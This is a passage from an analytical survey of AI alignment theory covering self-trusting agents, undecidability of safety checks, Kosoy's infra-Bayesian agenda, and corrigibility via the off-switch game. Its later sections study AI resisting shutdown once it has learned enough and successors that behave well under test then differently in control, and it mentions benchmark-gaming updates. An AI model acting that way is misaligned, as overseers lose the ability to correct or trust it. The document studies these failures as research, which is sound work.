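Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A standard puzzle shows why they need it. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if it foresaw that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses you $10. An ordinary agent would refuse at that point, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself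 into one that pays. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

The first theorem is about a version of UDT that chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification can then be replaced by one that produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its choices in one calculation never has to trust a later self.

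Another version of UDT makes each choice separately, so it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues first ruled out such cases by assuming that the agent never gets stuck in them, but they admitted that their proof then rested on a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

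Their main theorem does better. Its proof compares an action that forces a later choice with ordinary actions, as follows.

1. Forcing the later choice is worth the same as pretending to force it in a case where the later self would make that choice anyway. This is the fairness assumption again.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present and a later choice.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best present choice followed by whatever the later self calculates to be best.
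4. The agent knows that its later self will use the same decision procedure, and it assumes that the two choices will not conflict. The value in step 3 is therefore just the value of the best present choice without self-modification.

As the Vingean principle requires, the agent does not need to know what it will choose later. But step 3 assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which means that the agent values its later choice at least as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they say it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also allow each self-modification to change only one later response, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

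The Löbian obstacle does not arise in this setting, but the agent still has to be right about the quality of reasoning it has not yet done, which was the original difficulty. The theorem assumes that it is, and so solves a restricted version of the problem.

### When the agent misjudges its later choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which cites *Understanding Trust* as DHR25, weakens that assumption by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The error enters at step 3 and the other steps pass it on unchanged, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If ε is two units of utility, for example, a self-modification might seem to gain two units, but not two hundred. Any errors in the other steps would add to the total rather than multiply it.

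The note then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice many times and learns from the results. Its average error per round tends to zero. This is progress, because the agent no longer has to begin with perfect knowledge of its own judgement, but serious mistakes can still recur. If the agent made one only in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average would still tend to zero, yet the temptation would keep coming back. A single irreversible rewrite in one of those rounds could lose the original goal.

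The learning result also needs one of three further conditions. The first includes the assumption that the two choices are statistically independent. The second is that the agent's actual choice is at least as good as any ordinary alternative, whatever the later choice is. This condition is weaker, but under it the agent may settle for less than the best policy. Both versions also assume that the action with the highest true value is not a self-modification, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

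The third condition avoids that. It requires the agent to try every combination of present and later choices infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and each combination's average payoff to stay the same. The agent can explore without rewriting itself, because the fairness assumption lets it try the equivalent ordinary behaviour instead. But it still has to try every ordinary action, which could be fatal in a dangerous environment. Any approach that replaces proof with learning has to deal with this problem.

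The most important limitation of *Tiling Without Omniscience* is that its proofs assume the agent and its modified self share one system of estimates. A separately built successor would have its own, and the note leaves that case open. Its results are therefore about an agent that does not modify itself, which is a restricted version of trusting a new and more capable system.

### What undecidability rules out

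Several papers from 2026 suggest that the search is hopeless. They draw on Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to whether a program stays safe after its next self-modification. If a self-modification rule can make some safe program unsafe, then, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule would preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general.

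The first claim is correct, but the second does not follow from it. Suppose a program answers every question with the number 1, each self-modification adds one to its answer, and "safe" means that the program always gives an answer. The program will keep changing forever, but a one-line induction proves that it will always answer. This is true even if the same modification rule breaks other programs, for instance by making any program that answers 0 run forever. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one.

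Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one can check structural features of a program and verify a single fixed system at a single moment, and that the paper's theorem does not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe. The paper also considers restricting AI to finite machines that are certain to halt. Each such machine could be checked in principle, but according to the paper, this does not provide one guarantee for every finite configuration the system might turn into. Developers would not need that guarantee if they allowed only modifications from a class they know how to check.

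In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates to an AI. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other update. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate random, or hiding it from whoever proposes the updates, does not remove the limit.

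Only the combination is impossible, however. A gate can require a proof that each update is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones.

MIRI wanted an agent that could trust some capable successor, and did not require it to judge all possible programs. The undecidability results therefore concern a broader problem and do not show that MIRI's is insoluble. They also do not remove the Löbian obstacle, which arises even when the successor is an exact copy and the agent knows its design completely. A Gödel machine must trust its own proof system before it can accept an update whose value depends on further updates that the new system will approve with the same proofs.

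In practice, developers have mostly stopped asking for proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, and reports that working self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates and benchmark scores instead. Another result from Moser and colleagues shows how this reliance can fail without self-reference or deception. An AI might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, and so score zero. Each update then makes it solve one more task quickly but fail another. Every update passes the test because it raises the score, but after five updates the score has risen from zero to five while the number of tasks the AI can solve has fallen from ten to five. An occasional check with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so developers can guard against this particular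 failure, but passing the benchmark at every step does not show that the original goal has survived.

### Keeping the top level fixed

If a checkable design is possible, limiting what the AI can change might be one way to get it. A participant in a discussion of Demski's project proposed research that assumes a fixed top level in the learning algorithm. The AI that the algorithm produces could become very capable and improve itself in many ways, but the algorithm would stay as its developers wrote it. The developers would then need to understand one algorithm and what it tends to produce, instead of an endless series of redesigned successors. The participant thought current deep learning already fits this description.

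The survey by Zhang and colleagues mostly supports this. Existing systems rewrite their own prompts, add to their stored skills, adjust their weights, and in some cases edit the code that organises their work. Nearly all do this within a fixed framework, and the survey found no deployed system that had convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. But the top level, which was supposed to stay fixed, can change without any system rewriting itself, for example when developers use an AI to help design the next training algorithm.

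Demski also objected that without understanding what a learning algorithm has produced, nobody can rule out that the result contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He did not think studying what the algorithm converges to would help, because any interesting system would take too long to converge. The participant replied that a good enough guarantee would have to show that such agents were too limited and contained to start improving themselves, but did not say how to obtain one.

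The proposal restricts MIRI's problem by assuming that the AI never redesigns its own foundations. If developers could enforce that assumption, they would bypass the problem, because the AI would not have to trust successors of its own design. To enforce it, they would have to keep a very capable system from changing the underlying algorithm or persuading someone else to change it. The theorem assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, so it does not show how to keep it fixed.

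## Does learning theory answer MIRI's questions or replace them?

An agent that learns by trial and error may make a fatal mistake before learning to avoid it. Vanessa Kosoy has built a research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, around this and related difficulties. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how quickly, and under what conditions, a program can learn from data. Kosoy wants to extend it into a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and then use that theory to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Her agenda is the most complete alternative treatment of MIRI's questions.

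The learning-theoretic programme is only partly independent of MIRI. Kosoy was a research associate there when she appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021), and a later interviewer, Will Petillo, introduced her as an independent researcher with support from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. She developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, and MIRI listed it among its own work in 2020. Her agreement with MIRI about which questions matter is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from someone with no connection to it, although her methods are quite different from MIRI's.

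### Five problems

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, and lists five problems with it. Most have counterparts in MIRI's work, where Soares and Fallenstein gave separate headings to logical uncertainty and realistic world-models.

| Kosoy's problem | What is wrong with AIXI | Nearest problem at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | No real computer can run it | Logical uncertainty: judging mathematical claims before anyone has proved them |
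| Guarantees for the actual environment | It does well on average over its hypotheses, but perhaps not in the one world it inhabits | Reflective stability, and decisions in a world that contains predictors |
| Value ontology | Its goals can refer only to its own observations | Ontology identification |
| Cartesian privilege | It describes the world from its own point of view, as if it stood outside | Realistic world-models |
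| Descriptive agent theory | It defines an ideal agent, but cannot tell which real systems are agents or what they want | Value specification |

Kosoy's list of problems only loosely matches MIRI's. She treats limited computing power as part of the problem, whereas MIRI set it aside. Trust in successors has no separate entry, because she regards it as a case of the second problem. Corrigibility isn't on the list. Kosoy considers it an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise, though she thinks weak versions might be feasible. One is a "Hippocratic" principle that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own estimate, than if the user had acted alone.

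### Regret and traps

Kosoy's standard for success is a regret bound, a guarantee on how much worse a learning agent does than the best policy for the environment it is in. If the best policy earns *V* per round on average, the agent's regret after *T* rounds is

Regret(*T*) = *T* · *V* − E[total reward the agent received],

where E stands for the expected value. Regret should grow more slowly than *T*, because the loss per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret equals √*T*, for example, the agent loses 10 units over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The bound has to hold in every environment the agent considers possible. An average over possible environments is not enough for Kosoy, since people live in only one universe and need the AI to do well there.

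A trap is a mistake after which the agent can never again come close to the best policy's reward. Suppose there are two possible environments. In the first, pressing button A first brings a reward of 1 in every later round, and pressing button B first brings no reward in any of them. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before its first press. If it presses A with probability *p*, its expected regret over *T* later rounds is (1 − *p*)*T* in the first environment and *pT* in the second. At least one of these is *T*/2 or more, so no agent can have a regret bound that grows more slowly than *T* in both environments.

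Most proofs in the field avoid this by assuming that the agent can always return to any situation it has left. An AI that builds a successor with the wrong goal may have no way back, so this assumption excludes the case that worried MIRI.

Kosoy has looked for weaker assumptions. In one approach, the AI starts with some actions that its designers know to be safe, and can discover more by exploring those. The guarantee is then relative to the best policy the AI could have discovered safely. But with a rich set of hypotheses, the AI can establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

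In another approach, the AI can hand a decision to a human. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this approach, assuming that the human never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The AI mostly limits itself to actions it is fairly confident the human might take. This works if people can recognise the traps. But when the action is to switch on a more capable successor, a human who could reliably recognise a bad successor would already have solved much of MIRI's problem.

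Even without traps, learning can take impossibly long. Suppose the only reward in an environment comes from typing a password of twenty binary digits, and a wrong attempt returns the agent to the start. The environment is simple to describe and the agent can move around in it quickly, but there are over a million possible passwords, so the agent will need about half a million attempts on average. Each extra digit doubles that number. A good regret bound therefore cannot depend only on how simple the environment is and how quickly the agent can move around in it. Kosoy suggests treating the password as luck rather than as something to learn, but she has not yet turned this into a general theorem.

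### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Regret bounds usually also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. When none does, the situation is called nonrealizability. Kosoy thinks real agents are always in this situation, because an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses. Each hypothesis must therefore be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and much else. In her AXRP interview, she compared a perfect self-model to a prediction of your next action, which you could hear and then defy. She therefore regards self-improvement, and the fact that an agent is part of its own environment, as cases of nonrealizability.

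Ordinary Bayesian learning can fail badly here. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits and has two hypotheses. On hypothesis A, even-numbered bits are 0 nine times in ten and odd-numbered bits are 1 nine times in ten. On hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin toss. In fact, A is right about the even bits, but the odd bits are always 0. Each odd bit then counts five to one in favour of B, because B gave it a probability of 0.5 and A gave it 0.1. An even bit can count at most 1.8 to one in favour of A. The agent soon becomes almost certain of B and never learns the pattern in the even bits, although one of its hypotheses described it correctly.

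Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis stay silent about part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. "Even bits are 0 nine times in ten" becomes the set of all distributions that fit this description, whatever they imply about the odd bits. The set must be convex, which means that it includes every mixture of its members. If *M*(*a*) is the set of distributions that a hypothesis allows after action *a*, the agent values the action by the worst of them:

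value(*a*) = min E_μ[reward], over all distributions μ in *M*(*a*).

It then chooses the action with the highest value, as though an adversary picked the distribution.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. The agent knows that the first machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every play. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so an infra-Bayesian agent plays the second machine and can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent first has to decide how likely each probability is. If it spreads its belief evenly, it expects 0.5 from the first machine and 0.6 from the second, and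 makes the same choice. The two agents disagree if we change the ranges to 0.3–0.9 and 0.4–0.6. The Bayesian agent then plays the first machine, because it expects 0.6 from it and 0.5 from the second, while the infra-Bayesian agent still plays the second because its worst case is better.

An agent with only this one hypothesis never learns anything and keeps playing the second machine however often the first one pays out. To learn, it needs several hypotheses, some more specific than others. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) measures regret against the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first machine pays out at least 60% of the time, and this is true. An agent with low regret must then earn about 0.6 or more per play in the long run. It can do this with an incomplete description of the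 world, as long as the description is true and specific enough to act on.

Planning for the worst case can make an agent's choices conflict over time. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise it has to guess red or black, and wins if it is right. Before the draw, the better plan is to guess black, which wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, whereas guessing red might win on only 30. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and simply updates each probability distribution in its set, guessing black looks worse, because there may be no black balls at all. It therefore switches to red, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself to prevent the switch.

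Kosoy and Appel's update rule removes the conflict. For each distribution, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned in the cases now ruled out. A distribution with few black balls has many yellow ones, which makes this amount large, so the agent sticks to black. The rule meets part of MIRI's requirement of reflective stability, since new evidence alone no longer gives the agent a reason to change its plans. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

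### What the theorems cover

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved regret bounds for repeated choices with sets of distributions, but left open when an efficient algorithm could achieve them. Appel and Kosoy's framework is much more general. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but they determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as *T* raised to some power below 1. In the standard setting of many separate episodes with a finite number of states, their bound grows like √*T*, while the previous one grew like *T*^(2/3). Over a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring the other terms. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they do not know whether an efficient one could do as well.

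The framework also leaves out traps that last from one round to the next. Under each hypothesis, every action has a fixed set of possible outcomes that doesn't depend on earlier rounds. The environment may react to the agent's past behaviour, but only within those limits, so an early mistake never reduces what the agent can count on later. Appel and Kosoy have weakened the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, but they still assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

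Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on something closer to a trap. One of two slot machines paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally lost the player 1,000 units. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs and had a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs and had a median regret of 9.6, and a Bayesian agent that began with the correct 99% did exactly as well. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right belief.

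The test shows that planning for the worst helps an agent whose beliefs are badly wrong, but does considerably worse when the world is mostly safe. It does not show that such an agent can cope with irreversible mistakes, because a player who loses 1,000 units can keep playing. The implementation handles only problems in which nothing carries over between choices, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

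### Agents that model one another

The world may also contain other agents trying to predict the first one. Bayesian players can learn to play well against each other if each gives some weight, a "grain of truth", to the other's actual strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a class of players for which this holds. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation will finish.

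Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein responded by giving every player the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can be asked whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle answers correctly when the probability is above or below *p*, and may answer at random when it is exactly *p*. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction.

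*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach to games whose rules the players do not know. It describes a class of strategies that contains a grain of truth for every computable game. In some of these strategies, players choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable they think it is, and act on it. Their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The strategies are limit-computable, which means that a real computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has done so.

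Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles, and the solution works only if all the players use the same one. In effect, somebody must have designed the players to be compatible. Her objection seems to apply to the 2025 strategies too, because they also rely on a reflective oracle. An AI could perhaps share an oracle with its successor, but not with a rival that somebody else built.

An infra-Bayesian agent can instead treat the other player as the adversary it already plans against. This assumption is accurate in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, and two such agents will reach a Nash equilibrium if each has the right hypotheses. Guarantees for games in which both players could gain by cooperating are still an open problem.

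Kosoy also applies the theory to puzzles about predictors, since an agent cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating it. She says that infra-Bayesianism solves a large class of these puzzles, and so gives a formal version of updateless decision theory. Aryal and colleagues tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a visible $1 behind. Their agent correctly left the dollar whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. They gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it could calculate the best choice without having to learn anything.

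### Learning about computations

A metacognitive agent, as Kosoy uses the term, has hypotheses about computations as well as about the outside world. It can test its hypotheses about computations by running programs. It might run many games between two chess programs and learn that one nearly always beats the other, without proving anything about either. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment on its computer and then use what it has learned to plan in the outside world, where mistakes may be permanent. Kosoy thinks it could also improve its own learning algorithm this way.

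She compares this with MIRI's method of logical induction and makes four criticisms:

- Logical induction guarantees something about the agent's beliefs, whereas she wants a guarantee about how well the agent achieves its goals.
- Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful indication of how long that is. The method also learns from a fixed list of theorems, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient. An agent should choose which programs to run.
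- It takes no account of how much computation a real machine could afford.
- It does not use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

These are reasonable things to want, but no theorem about metacognitive agents yet provides them. In a later update, Kosoy said the framework seemed increasingly important and still needed an in-depth analysis. The two approaches may also be closer than her criticisms suggest, because the forecasting part of Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does.

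### Goals about things the agent cannot see

AIXI's goals concern only its observations, but MIRI's diamond-making AI has to care about carbon atoms it never sees. One of Kosoy's proposals is to attach rewards to hidden states of the world. The designers describe the world in the terms that matter to them and leave the rest open. Every more detailed hypothesis must come with a translation of its states into the designers' terms. If the AI learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it can still use the translation to judge outcomes.

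This keeps MIRI's requirement that a goal should survive a change in the AI's model. But two hypotheses may predict the same observations and differ on how much diamond there is. No experiment can tell them apart, so an agent may act on the wrong one for ever, even in a world without traps. Kosoy is looking for conditions under which this cannot happen.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that general regret bounds would handle such problems. He expected to need specific solutions for specific failures, including "ontological crises", in which an AI's model changes and its goal no longer refers to anything. He argued that if an AI needed a special mechanism to survive such a crisis, nobody could prove a good regret bound for it without discussing that mechanism. Kosoy replied that she did not think they disagreed. She disliked the term "ontological crisis" because it presupposed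 a particular framing, but she agreed that researchers need to understand how an agent can have goals about things it does not observe. She compared her method to cryptography, where a theorem can cover every possible attack without listing them, if its assumptions hold.

The comparison works only if the theorem uses the right reward. If the reward depends only on observations, a regret bound can hold even when the AI loses track of diamond. To answer Byrnes, Kosoy needs a bound for rewards that depend on more than observations, where learning is hardest to guarantee.

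Her more radical proposal is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which also deals with the way AIXI describes the world from its own point of view. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she illustrated this with an AI whose camera is covered by a towel. For AIXI, the theory that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicist would find that theory absurd, because it makes the laws of nature depend on one particular camera.

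A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, together with the results of computations. The agent knows its own program and looks for it in that universe. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers how the universe would look if its program responded to the sight of a red room by raising its left hand, and how it would look if the program raised its right hand instead. If the universe would look different in the two cases, it must be running the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

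The agent's goals then concern which computations the universe runs and what results they produce. This lets the agent care about things it never observes, but it also changes MIRI's diamond problem. Kosoy acknowledged that for such an agent a simulation is as good as the real thing. An AI that wanted paperclips would be content with a computer simulating them, and one that wanted diamond would presumably accept simulated diamond, whereas MIRI asked for real diamond. Someone who thinks a simulated person matters as much as any other may not mind this, but that view is disputed, and the theory builds it in.

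In the original version, the agent could never rule out that the universe was running a given program at some finer level of detail. Because it always planned for the worst case, it could not sensibly want a program not to run, even one that simulates suffering. Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework, and has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory. The original article proved no bounds on the agent's losses.

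### Learning what the user wants

Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed Computational Superimitation, is her proposal for turning this theory into an aligned AI. The AI would work out a user's goals and pursue them better than the user could. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would

1. find all the agents in it;
2. identify the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
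3. infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using in each hypothesis the utility function of the user found there.

Kosoy proposes finding agents with a measure that is high when a system pursues some goal well and the goal is simple to describe compared with the system's behaviour. Any system can be said to have the goal of doing exactly what it does, but this does not raise the measure, because describing that goal takes as much information as describing the behaviour. The AI would start up in a room with one person, each able to see what the other does, and would identify its user by looking for the agent with which it has this close causal connection. It would infer the person's goals from the time before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing those goals later.

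This would keep MIRI's requirement for value specification in full, since the AI would act on the world directly and without limits on its abilities. Most of the argument for it is still conjecture. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from unimportant differences. This is false as stated, though other versions may be true. People are also far from ideal agents, and mistakes in inferring their goals could cancel the benefit of pursuing those goals more competently. Another conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. If nothing like this holds, the AI might act on beliefs that the user would find disastrous, such as that it lives in a simulation and should please whoever runs it.

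In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy wrote that she nevertheless expects a full superintelligence to be easier to align than the restricted one MIRI had in mind. Before relying on such an AI, she would want a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been confirmed by computational experiments and other sciences. In 2023, she said most of the work on that theory was still to come.

### Was formal proof the mistake?

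Kosoy thinks much of MIRI's research suffered from taking formal proof as its model of reasoning. In her view, people reason by experimenting, in the world or in their heads. They build models to explain the results and use the models to decide what to do or think about next. Even someone checking a proof relies on a learned model of the language the proof is written in.

MIRI did not believe that a real AI would think in formal logic. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 work on successors used logic as a simplification because it came with standard tools for reasoning about itself, although it represents most real environments poorly. Kosoy's criticism is therefore strongest as the claim that this simplification created a difficulty real agents would not have. One can test this by restating the successor problem in her framework.

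Suppose an AI knows that it will earn at least 0.5 per round if it keeps control. It could instead hand over to a successor too complex to model fully. If it knows only that the successor will earn between 0 and 1 per round, the worst case is 0, so it keeps control. That is cautious, but MIRI wanted an agent that could approve at least some successors cleverer than itself. But the AI will hand over if it has good evidence for a hypothesis under which the successor earns at least 0.6. It does not have to predict the successor's individual choices, which satisfies MIRI's Vingean principle. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because no proof system has to prove its own soundness.

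But the AI still has to get that evidence. It could hand over control and see what happens, but a bad successor is a trap, and Appel and Kosoy's theorems assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. It could first run the successor on its own computer, as a metacognitive agent would, but this is safe only if running programs is harmless. Kosoy points out that an AI that assumed this might simulate a malign agent that then escapes. The assumption is least secure for programs like a clever successor. Even a confined successor might behave well during the tests and differently once it was in control.

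In her second AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism and metacognitive agents together already cover questions about building smarter agents "in some sense". *Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory page on the Alignment Forum, however, calls the applications to reflection speculative. Nobody has yet proved that an agent of this kind would approve a more capable successor for good reasons.

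Kosoy's diagnosis is right about the Löbian obstacle. Her framework dissolves it, and Demski's work on probability and expected utility also suggested that it could be dissolved. Self-trust remains a problem in a restricted form, which an agent can solve only if it can test a successor safely and the tests predict the successor's later behaviour well. Developers can at least investigate whether a particular test is secure and realistic, whereas no investigation will let a consistent proof system prove its own soundness.

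## Does uncertainty about human wishes make an AI corrigible?

Kosoy left corrigibility off her list of problems because she found the concept hard to formalise. MIRI had already tried. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced corrigibility as a new area of research, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described what they wanted. A corrigible agent

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
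- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself, and creates only agents that are corrigible too.

They thought that failing to produce such agents was reason enough to abandon a project. But they could not state the whole list of demands mathematically, so they started with shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also separates shutdown from the demands about deception and repair.

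In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes. The task is to find an overall utility function that makes the agent meet five conditions:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
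3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions concern incentives as well as behaviour, for the same reason that MIRI distrusted penalties for deception.

The last two conditions are in tension. An agent that makes sure every new piece of software obeys the button has less time for its normal goal, and the conditions do not specify how much time it should give up. An agent that put protecting its button above everything else might waste enormous resources checking it repeatedly. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

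"Corrigibility" (2015) also considers making the agent uncertain about its goal, and quickly rejects the idea. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent, unsure what satisfies people most, would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them.

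### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, thought uncertainty was more promising. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is not sure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which. The robot's options are worth

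- 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2 if it acts at once;
- 0 if it switches itself off;
- 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6 if it waits and the human never makes mistakes.

The robot does best to wait, because the human will stop the action only if it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch or to switch itself off, so it meets MIRI's second and third conditions within the game. This gives it no reason to risk being shut down by lightning, which strikes regardless of whether the action is good.

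People do make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 · 10 · (1 − *e*) − 0.4 · 10 · *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls below 2 once *e* is greater than 0.4, and the robot then does better to ignore the human. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is more than one half, it should wait only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be if it went ahead. We sometimes want a robot to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer her an off switch.

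Designers could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a robot achieved less for the human, and that the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

### When the AI has learned all it can

A robot that becomes 99% sure an action is good will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. The robot can therefore stop deferring as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by offering the human the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

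MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but does not know the colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since whatever they make afterwards will at least be the right colour. The AI instead asks them for the colour. Once they say red, it has nothing more to learn from them and no reason to let them switch it off.

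The AI can become uncooperative before it finishes learning. If it foresees that it could learn the colour by staying switched on, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown. Making the colour impossible to learn would not help, because the AI defers to people only if it thinks their choices reflect something it cares about, and then it can learn from those choices.

Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, disagreed. He maintained that such an AI would let people switch it off for the reasons given in the original paper, and stressed that it would start from weak assumptions and converge only gradually. He also thought that MIRI undervalued having an AI learn what people want. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where nobody can guess the answer but writing down a method for calculating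 it is real progress.

Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. Finding one would be progress towards an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but he saw no progress towards one that people *can* switch off. If the rule is wrong, the AI will learn all it can from people and then pursue the wrong goal.

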